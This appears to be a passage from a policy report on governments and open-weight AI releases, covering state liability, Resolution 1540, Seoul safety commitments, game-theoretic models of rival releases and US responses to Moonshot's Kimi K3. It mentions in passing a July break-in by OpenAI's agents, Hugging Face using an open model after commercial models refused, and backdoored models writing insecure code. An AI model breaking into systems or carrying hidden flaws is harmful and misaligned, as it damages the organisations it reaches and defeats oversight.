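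Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a much broader duty. They start from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. They combine it with the human right to life and conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. If they are right, a government would have to control private releases as well as its own. But they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still debated, and their argument concerns extinction, a far more severe harm than a week-long hospital closure.

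Even a strong legal claim might never reach a judge. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both countries consent, and neither China nor the UAE has given general consent. The victims' governments would probably have to negotiate, and might drop the claim in return for something they wanted more.

Space law shows that governments can agree on stricter rules by treaty, though no such treaty exists for AI models. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite is liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if the country took every precaution. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

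### Weapons and Resolution 1540

Suppose the group had used the model to make a nerve agent. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds all UN members. It forbids them to support non-state groups that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to control exports of related materials.

A government that knowingly gave such a group a model trained for weapons work would almost certainly break the resolution. If it instead published a general model, a lawyer for the victims could argue that free expert advice falls under the ban on "any form of support". The government would answer that it cannot support a group it does not know exists. The government's reading seems better, though no court has ruled on the question.

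It is equally uncertain whether the rule on exports covers released weights. "Related materials" include technology that could help make these weapons, if it appears in international control arrangements or on a country's own control list. Those arrangements usually exempt information in the public domain. A government could claim that exemption for weights it had just published, but the argument is circular because the government itself made them public. The case for applying the resolution would be stronger if a country had put models with dangerous chemical knowledge on its own list.

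If a private company had published the weights, the resolution would place no duty on the company, but the company's government would have to explain why it had no controls. The UN committee that monitors the resolution reviews countries' reports but cannot punish them.

### What developers promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers, including G42, Mistral and Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to release a model at all in extreme cases. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), describes all 16 as companies, although one of them, TII, is a government laboratory. In the announcement, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, described the institute as committed to open-sourcing its language models.

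The signatories' frameworks were due by the AI summit in France in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by that March. G42 had, but TII, Mistral and Zhipu had not. Stelling and colleagues still counted twelve in December. TII may have reasonably decided that its small models were not frontier models, but its larger models had earned it a place among the signatories.

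The hospital company may not learn much from a published framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. Many developers promised only to "consider" pausing, and often did not make clear who could veto a release. G42 mentioned a role close to a chief risk officer but did not describe it in detail. These scores measure what developers wrote down, and some may do more in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had since published fuller frameworks, but that some still lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers.

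A signatory that breaks the Seoul promises faces no legal penalty but does face embarrassment, which probably hurts a company with nervous customers more than a laboratory with one owner.

### Parliaments, auditors and information requests

People in the releasing country may be able to learn more than victims abroad. In India, any citizen can ask a public body for its records under the Right to Information Act. IIT Bombay, which leads BharatGen, would have to answer a request for its safety tests, although it could withhold material that affects national security. Sarvam is a private company and could probably refuse, so a citizen would have to ask the ministry what it knew.

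In France, members of parliament can question ministers, and the national audit court can examine how the government spent its AI budget. An auditor could easily discover that nobody had paid for a misuse review. French administrative courts can also order the state to compensate people harmed by its mistakes.

The UAE has weaker checks. Its Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, can advise the government but not overrule it. The man who chairs both ATRC and the council above it could immediately demand an explanation from TII, but nobody could make him share it.

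Chinese officials also answer mainly to their superiors. They can act against a company quickly. In 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. If a published model embarrassed the leadership, both executives and officials might lose their jobs, but foreign victims would still get no compensation or public account of what went wrong.

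### Are states more accountable than firms?

Governments may be better able than firms to answer for harm because they last longer and can pay compensation. A start-up whose model shut down hospitals could go bankrupt, while a government would still exist twenty years later. In a democracy, voters can also remove the people who approved the release, and a minister may have to resign over a mistake that a company's shareholders would forgive.

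The opposing case is that a state controls many of the ways it could be held to account. It can claim immunity in foreign courts, classify its test results and decide whether to investigate itself. Voters rarely choose a government because of one AI model, and the people harmed may live in another country.

| Who published the weights | What foreign victims can do | What people at home can do |
|---|---|---|
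| American company | Sue it where it has money | Sue, or press for regulation |
| Chinese private company | Sue, with little hope of collecting | Complain to officials |
| Public laboratory in a democracy | Face immunity in many courts | Vote, request records, sometimes sue |
| Public laboratory in Abu Dhabi | Face immunity in many courts | Appeal to its leaders |

Foreign victims can most easily hold a developer to account when it is a company with assets in their country, though they may still fail to prove causation. A democratic government may be more accountable to its own citizens than a company is, if they can find out who approved the release and what the tests showed. The claim that states are more accountable is weakest for a government that neither voters nor foreign courts can challenge, and Abu Dhabi's is close to being one.

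## How does one country's release change what other countries decide?

Even when a government can't hold another country to account for publishing weights, the release can affect what the government decides to do with its own models. It lowers the added risk of publishing a comparable model and gives other countries a base model to build on. It can also pressure rivals to publish so that they don't lose users, or alarm them into restricting their own models.

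### Less added risk from the next release

Once a dangerous ability is public, another model with the same ability adds little risk. Moonshot relied on this reasoning when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills to just below those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both companies are Chinese, but the same reasoning applies across borders. Mistral's Large 4 was worse than the same DeepSeek model at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, so French officials had less to worry about than if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

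A fair comparison has to include the cost of running each model as well as its test scores. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, while the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models runs on one. If a country released a model that hacked as well as Kimi K3 but ran on a single processor, many more criminals could use it.

### Base models for other countries

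A release also changes what other countries can build. By January 2026, 23 of the model projects in CNAS's index were building on an existing open-weight model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 36 uses of a base model among them, because some projects use several.

| Base model | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
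| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

These families account for 35 of the 36 uses, and American companies supplied nearly two-thirds.

Of the projects that used Qwen, only Singapore's SEA-LION began before 2025. One more followed in each quarter of that year, two in Thailand, one in the UAE and one in Uganda. Qwen spread much faster among developers in general. Luong reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, and that by the end of the year developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 by August.

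Governments have been slower to switch to Chinese models. In its August update, CNAS found that 14 of the 25 projects that disclosed a base model used Llama. Chinese models appeared in six countries, including Egypt, which uses Qwen, and Kazakhstan, which built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

A government can produce a model to release more cheaply by starting from a published base model, so one company's release can lead to many more. Later developers may also improve on the original. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official models with versions fine-tuned by others. At every size, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and small models gained the most. The tests covered ordinary reasoning and knowledge, not dangerous tasks.

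Governments that build on foreign models also depend on what their suppliers publish next. In the spring, Meta and Alibaba seemed to be closing their best models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* warned that some governments would have to find another base or train models from scratch, which might add to the supply of open models. A decision to withhold in one country could therefore lead to more releases elsewhere. The shortage of models to build on has not occurred, because both companies have since published large models again. But fear of being cut off has helped raise the share of government-backed model projects that train from scratch to about 40 per cent, according to CNAS.

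### Pressure to publish

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the usual example of a release that put pressure on rivals. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that American laboratories later published open-weight models, and that some American firms moved work to Chinese models to save money. OpenAI published gpt-oss about seven months after R1. It may have been responding to DeepSeek, but it may also have wanted customers who need to keep their data in-house, or the goodwill of an administration that favoured open models.

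There is some statistical evidence that a rival's release affects whether others publish. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that developers were less likely to publish a model the further it was ahead of the best open one. With an extra lead of 10 points on a 100-point scale, they were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish. If this pattern holds, a foreign release that improves the best open model should make other developers more likely to publish, because it shrinks their lead. But this is a correlation, mostly among companies, and a ministry that earns nothing from its model may react differently.

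Competition can also make a company publish less. Xu and colleagues model an established developer that expects a new competitor. The material it publishes helps customers adapt its model, but some of that material also helps them switch to the competitor's. When customers are worth keeping but could easily leave, the developer does better by publishing less.

Restrictions by one country may push another towards openness. Jin and colleagues studied how often developers forked language-model projects, or copied the code to work on it. Around major American policy events such as new chip controls, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States. One explanation is that Chinese developers wanted models they could run and change without American permission.

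Jin and colleagues describe this as an association and don't claim it is causal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first broad chip controls, and that release would have drawn Chinese developers to language models anyway. China had also promoted open-source software for years before the controls.

### Pressure to restrict in the summer of 2026

After seeing a powerful foreign model, a government may realize how dangerous its own next model might be and decide to keep that model within the country. In June and July 2026, the United States and China considered or imposed limits on access within a few weeks of each other.

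| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and limits it to selected American organisations |
| 12 June | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users |
| June | OpenAI delays the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request |
| 1 July | The US government lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
| 7 July | Reuters reports Chinese meetings on limiting foreign access to advanced models |
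| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |

Beijing may not have copied Washington, despite the order of events. Chinese officials began work on their new export rules in the first half of the year, possibly before the American order. Both governments had also known since April that Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. According to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Chinese authorities worried that the United States might use Mythos against Chinese interests. That worry could have led them to start the meetings even if Washington had restricted nothing.

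Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy quoted in the South China Morning Post, said that as open models became as risky as Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026). This forecast has not come true so far, since Beijing's October draft promised automatic licences for open releases.

The American restrictions also concerned closed models. Even if they prompted the Chinese meetings, that would show only that one country's restrictions can lead to another's, not that publishing weights can lead to restrictions. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, the US government reportedly left open-weight models out of its new review, apparently to encourage American ones. If that was a response to Chinese releases, it was a move towards openness.

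### What the formal models assume

Researchers have built several mathematical models of open release. The main ones leave out either rival releasers or the harm from misuse.

| Model | Are there rival releasers? | Does misuse have a cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Mladenovic and colleagues | Yes, companies or countries | No |
| Xu and colleagues | One newcomer with its own model | No |
| Landolt and colleagues | No | Yes |
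| Commey | Only in the background | Yes |

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) comes closest to modelling a contest between states. Each player in its game wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible. A player that publishes gains help from outside developers, but its rivals learn from what it published. The players know the size of all these gains in advance.

The result depends on who is ahead. Suppose a leader has made 10 units of progress and a follower 6, and either would gain 2 from outside help by publishing. If the leader would learn only 1 from the follower's model, the follower can narrow the gap from 4 to 3 by publishing. If the follower would learn 3 from the leader's model, publishing would cut the leader's lead to 3, so the leader keeps its model closed. This fits the broad pattern in which Chinese companies publish their best models while most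 American ones sell access to theirs. But Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society as total scientific progress, so in their model a release can't do harm.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a game between one laboratory, one defender and one attacker. The defender has the harder job because it has to find a weakness, write and test a repair, and wait for users to install it. They find that giving the defender early access works better than giving the model to both sides at once. This works only if the attacker stays a generation behind during the head start, which ends if another country publishes an equally good model.

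Commey compares keeping a model closed with several ways of releasing it, judging each by its effect on society as a whole. In this analysis, other countries' releases matter only because they help attackers and defenders find substitutes sooner. With illustrative values, the best policy was to give chosen defenders access about 1.7 years before publication, which did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The ranking was sensitive to these values, and keeping the model closed was best in about 8 per cent of cases when Commey varied them a little and in 32 per cent when the variation was wide.

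Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. A foreign release breaks this assumption, because everyone can download the model on the same day.

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) covers bargaining between a general developer and a specialist under rules on what counts as open, rather than how one country's release affects other countries' decisions.

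### A two-country game

A simple game with invented numbers can include both rivalry and misuse. Countries A and B have equally capable models, and neither has published yet. A country that publishes alone gains 6 in influence and business. If both publish, they share the users and gain 3 each. Criminals anywhere can use a published model, so each country loses 4 from the first release, whichever of them made it. Each loses only 1 more from the second, because criminals already have an equally good model.

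In each cell, A's result comes first.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A publishes** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

Country A does better by publishing its weights whether or not country B does. By publishing, A gets 2 instead of 0 if B withholds, and loses 2 instead of 4 if B publishes. B is in the same position, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both publish and lose 2 each, although both would have preferred that neither publish.

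Now suppose the models are more dangerous, so that the first release costs each country 7 and everything else stays the same.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **A publishes** | −1, −7 | −5, −5 |

A country that publishes alone now loses 1, so if A expects B to withhold, A will withhold too. But if A expects B to publish, A will still publish, because losing 5 is better than losing 7. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if each country is confident enough that the other will withhold.

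If *p* is the probability that B withholds, A's expected payoff is −5 + 4*p* from publishing and −7 + 7*p* from withholding. Withholding is therefore better only if A trusts B enough to put *p* above two-thirds. A government that thought its rival equally likely to publish or withhold would publish, even though it knew that both might end up losing 5.

A country is less willing to publish its model first if the danger is greater. Once the other country has published, however, publishing brings a gain of 3 and an added loss of 1 regardless of how much harm the first release did, so greater danger no longer deters it.

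### Where real decisions differ

Governments often don't decide whether model weights are released. Even if China and the United States trusted each other completely, a company in either country could still release its weights openly. A government can promise restraint only if it has the power to stop its own developers, which China has and France seems to lack.

Countries can also respond to each other over time. Suppose the amounts in the first table are yearly, and B could match A's release within three months. A would gain 0.5 in those months and then lose 2 a year, so its gain would be gone after another three months. A patient government might therefore withhold its weights even in the first game, if it believed that B would publish only in response. But if it expected B to publish soon anyway, it would have reason to release first.

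Countries A and B are seldom equal. If B's model is much weaker than A's, B's release adds little danger and can't attract as many users as A's. B may also care more about outside help, as the follower does in Mladenovic and colleagues' game. B would then lose more than A from an agreement that both will withhold their weights, and might want something in return, such as access to A's closed model.

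The game also leaves out what each country gains by using the other's model. If that gain were worth more than 2 to each country, both would do better in the first game if both published than if both withheld. Most national language models are useful and not very dangerous, so releasing them probably poses no dilemma.

### "Others will release it anyway"

People who favour publishing a powerful model often argue that withholding it is pointless because someone else will release one like it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly that no country can contain models by itself and that restrictions push users towards foreign suppliers and unsupervised tools. In a survey Gomes cites, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools they had prohibited. This is good evidence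 that people get around bans on existing tools, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone would publish a model that only one laboratory has been able to build.

The argument is sound when an equally capable model is already public, because withholding a second one barely hinders criminals and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, it first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attack commands. According to Commey, it finished the work with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A government deciding whether to release a model equal to GLM-5.2 would have had little security reason to withhold it.

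This argument is weaker if a rival state has an equal model but keeps it secret. Publishing would give that state nothing new, but it would help ordinary criminals, who could never have stolen or built such a model. Commey's illustrative values give sophisticated attackers a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, and defenders a 50 per cent chance. Small-time criminals would have almost no chance, so a release would add the most to what they can do. The decision to publish would then depend on whether the help to defenders and other users outweighed this extra crime and the risk of permanent harm.

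The argument fails when the releaser is ahead, because releasing a model then makes the danger start sooner. Suppose misuse of a model would cause 12 units of harm a year, and a rival will publish an equally capable one in five months. Publishing today adds five months of misuse, or 5 units of harm, which the rival's later release doesn't undo.

Those months can be valuable. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, criminals could have searched for the same weaknesses while Mozilla was still repairing them. The gap AISI measured in cyber ability suggests how long such a head start might last, but it is an average for past models, so we can't use it to predict when, or whether, a particular rival will publish.

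A leading country that predicts its rivals will catch up may also help make that happen. If it publishes its best model, rivals can build on it and catch up sooner. When the country considers its next release, it can then justify publishing by citing strong foreign competitors that its last release helped create.

The argument is most misleading when every country uses it. In the second game, A publishes because it expects B to, and B publishes because it expects A to. Both predictions are correct, but each country loses 5 when both could have lost nothing.

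With more countries, the prediction can look even safer. Suppose ten countries have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of publishing within a year. Any one of them can truthfully say that one of the other nine will probably do it:

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

But some of those countries may be considering publication only because they expect another to go first. If they stopped relying on that argument, and each became only 2 per cent likely to publish, the chance that at least one of the nine would publish would be about 17 per cent. No country could bring about that change alone, because if only one of the ten became more careful, there would still be an 87 per cent chance of a release by at least one of the other nine.

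## What can a government do about weights another country has published?

Once a foreign developer has published a model's weights, other governments can't undo the release. They can still act against the people who use the model, the companies that host it, and the developer that will build the next one. The United States considered acting against all three after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. By early December it had tightened access to chips and cloud computing but had not restricted the published weights.

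American officials worried that criminals might use Chinese models to attack American companies, and that American companies might come to depend on Chinese suppliers. These worries need different remedies, because a rule for law-abiding businesses can reduce dependence but criminals would ignore it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the same evaluator's broader ranking and cost 40 per cent less. A company that spent $10 million a year on Opus 4.8 could save about $4 million by switching, if Kimi K3 did the same work with the same number of tokens.

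On 22 July, five days before Moonshot published the weights, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of stealing from Fable. He said that Moonshot had built a covert platform to distil American models and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). Distilling a model means training another one on its answers. The technique is common, and Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation the same week (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The administration could therefore threaten Moonshot without opposing open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and said that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

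China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases, and threatened to take "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests.

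Anthropic released Fable in June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could hardly have trained most of such a large model on Fable's answers. But it could have used them in the last stages of training, when a fairly small amount of good data can make a difference. In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) stated in a joint advisory on distillation that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train Kimi K3. The advisory also lists several Claude models from 2025 among Moonshot's sources. If the agencies are right, the short gap between Fable and Kimi K3 doesn't rebut the wider charge that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't easily check the agencies' claims, because the account records belong to American companies.

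### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

The threats led to few measures. In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation. A month later, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials had still not punished or restricted Chinese AI companies.

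| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning to American laboratories about distillation | Issued in September, advice only |
| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July, none known |
| Duty to disclose the use of Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal contract work | Recommended by two House committees |
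| General ban on using Chinese weights | None |

### Why US export law leaves published weights alone

American export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction. One practical reason is that a licence needs a known recipient, and a published file has none. Just Security published an essay arguing that controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

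The other reason is constitutional. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in an encryption case, that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. Weights differ from source code because nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

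The "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which the Commerce Department soon decided to rescind, kept this approach. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, since there was little point in restricting a model weaker than one people could already download. A strong enough Chinese open release would therefore have removed the licence requirement for some American closed models.

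In June 2026 the department used export controls against closed models much more forcefully. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the department told Anthropic the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was legally unusual, and China's draft rules do the opposite.

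The government thus put its strictest control on models whose developer could still monitor users, and no control on models whose users no one can monitor. This makes sense only in terms of what officials can enforce. Anthropic could obey an order to cut off access, but no one could carry out such an order for Kimi K3.

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* places the June order in a long history of officials choosing between controlling too little and controlling too much. Officials can correct either mistake if the model is closed, and they lifted the order on 1 July. They can't recall dangerous weights after allowing an American company to publish them.

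### Chips, cloud computing and access to American models

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". For Chinese models, the most promising chokepoints affect the development of the next model. The US government can limit the computing power a developer uses for training, and American laboratories can make their own models harder to copy.

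In November the Commerce Department closed a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling them this access. The department said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

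According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips that a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. Kratsios said Moonshot had obtained its servers in Thailand.

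The rule may slow Moonshot's next model, but it does nothing about Kimi K3, which is already published. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that Alibaba's and Huawei's chips could run Kimi K3 within a day of its publication. A shortage of chips is also one reason Chinese companies publish weights, so a tighter limit might make their models weaker but give them more reason to publish.

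American laboratories can defend themselves against distillation. The three security agencies advise them to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history, a feature that had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning. However, a laboratory that alters its answers will sometimes mislead an honest customer. OpenAI also can't block anyone from training on the answers of gpt-oss-20b, one of the models on the agencies' list, because its weights are open.

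### Bans on use

The easiest thing a government can do is ban foreign models from its own offices. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025. In November 2026, two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Even these bans are hard to enforce, because officials may not know which model a product uses. The maker of the popular coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. In September, Reuters found that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

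A commercial ban would be harder still. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The ban worked partly because antivirus software is of little use without regular updates from its maker. A downloaded model needs no updates, so a company could keep using one secretly. Most large companies would probably obey anyway, because an employee could report them.

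Attackers would not comply with a ban on using the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn. According to press reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If South Korea had forbidden its banks to use DeepSeek, the attacker could still have used the model against them.

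*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their country of origin. Washington couldn't force Moonshot to submit a model, but it could bar American companies from deploying an untested one. The same rule would apply to a dangerous American model, which a ban based on origin wouldn't cover.

### Country-of-origin labels

The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure, requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Reuters reports that the aim is to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb would have to disclose that its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen.

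The House committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. If researchers found a hidden flaw in Qwen, a hospital could check the lists for its AI products to see whether it was affected.

The main difficulty in writing a rule on Chinese models is deciding which models count as Chinese. Suppose an American company fine-tunes Qwen, uses the fine-tuned model to write training examples, and trains a new American model on them. The new model contains none of Qwen's weights but may reproduce some of its behavior. A rule would need a cut-off, and companies would design products to fall just outside it.

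A label with only the word "Chinese" on it also leaves out how a company uses the model and whether the model has flaws. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through American providers, which keep the data separate. That removes the risk of sending customer records to China, but not the risk of flaws in the model itself.

### Pressure on hosting platforms

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could press it to remove Kimi K3. That would make the model harder for casual users to get. But copies would remain on Chinese sites and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it, and Hugging Face's staff would also have to find modified versions posted under other names.

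Pressure on cloud companies would matter more for the largest models. Few businesses have enough processors to run Kimi K3 themselves, so most rent access to it. If the big American cloud companies stopped offering it, many customers would switch to another model. This pressure wouldn't work for a model that runs on a laptop, and it wouldn't stop a criminal who rented servers and installed Kimi K3 without telling the servers' owner.

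### Sanctions on developers

The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which stops others from supplying it with American technology without a licence. Americans can still download what the company publishes. Zhipu is on the list, for example, yet Hugging Face was free to use its GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, describes a listing as a way to block American access to a company's models, but Zhipu's case suggests otherwise.

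The Treasury could go further by freezing a developer's American assets and forbidding Americans to do business with it. Sanctioning Moonshot in this way would damage its paid service. It could also affect who can host Kimi K3's weights, because Moonshot's licence requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, which sanctions would prevent.

It is less clear whether sanctions would stop ordinary people from using weights they can download for free. Most US sanctions rest on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court seems to have decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

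Sanctions might still deter other developers from distilling American models. But China could retaliate, perhaps by banning the export of new weights. A ban would hurt the American companies that use Chinese weights, although some members of Congress might welcome it.

### Stronger defences

Only better defences work against copies that criminals already have. Governments can warn companies about new attack methods, pay for repairs to public systems, and arrange for defenders to use the best closed models before similar abilities become public. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggested that small, poorly protected companies were most at risk, so basic measures such as installing updates promptly should help.

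Defenders have little time to repair their systems. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A bank may be able to repair its systems in that time, but a town hall with old software and one technician probably can't.

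A commentary from the International Center for Law & Economics argues that policymakers pay too much attention to restricting access to chips and too little to defences such as identity checks, monitoring and security controls. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, since fixing a vulnerability protects against every model that would have exploited it. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because governments can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders but can't protect a population from a new virus with a software update.

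### Building an American alternative

The United States has also tried to give its companies a domestic alternative to foreign open models. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, developers would still decide whether to publish their weights, but the government would encourage them to do so, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. The following month the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million, about half of it from the government, for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for science.

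That is a small sum for competing with Moonshot, and the strongest American open models have come from companies. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Eleven days before the release, the House committees had found that America had no open model at the price and performance businesses wanted. Ergo weakens that finding, but a company that already uses Kimi may not switch to a weaker model just because it is American.

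Several proposals would increase the supply of American open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls for legal protection, or a "safe harbour", for American developers who publish weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin urges the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer models would help ordinary users, who don't try to remove safeguards, but criminals could keep using Kimi K3, and a stronger American model would give them another option.

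Free models may also reduce the money available for frontier research. OpenAI's Dean Ball has argued that open weights discourage investment in better models. An essay from the International Center for Law & Economics argues, against this view, that customers who abandon an expensive closed model for a free one have decided that the extra ability isn't worth the price. That answers Ball as far as customers' interests go, but a government might still want the better model for defence, even if few customers would pay for it.

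### Should a government restrict foreign weights?

Supporters of restrictions compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House committees fear that models will be even harder to remove, since people can rename them and build them into other products.

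The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A network operator depends on Huawei for repairs and updates, while a company with its own copy of Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Moonshot does. The company depends on Moonshot only for the next version, and may be able to switch to Ergo or a Mistral model. The comparison is stronger for hidden flaws. If a developer had trained a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, testers might miss the flaw, and running the model in America would not remove it.

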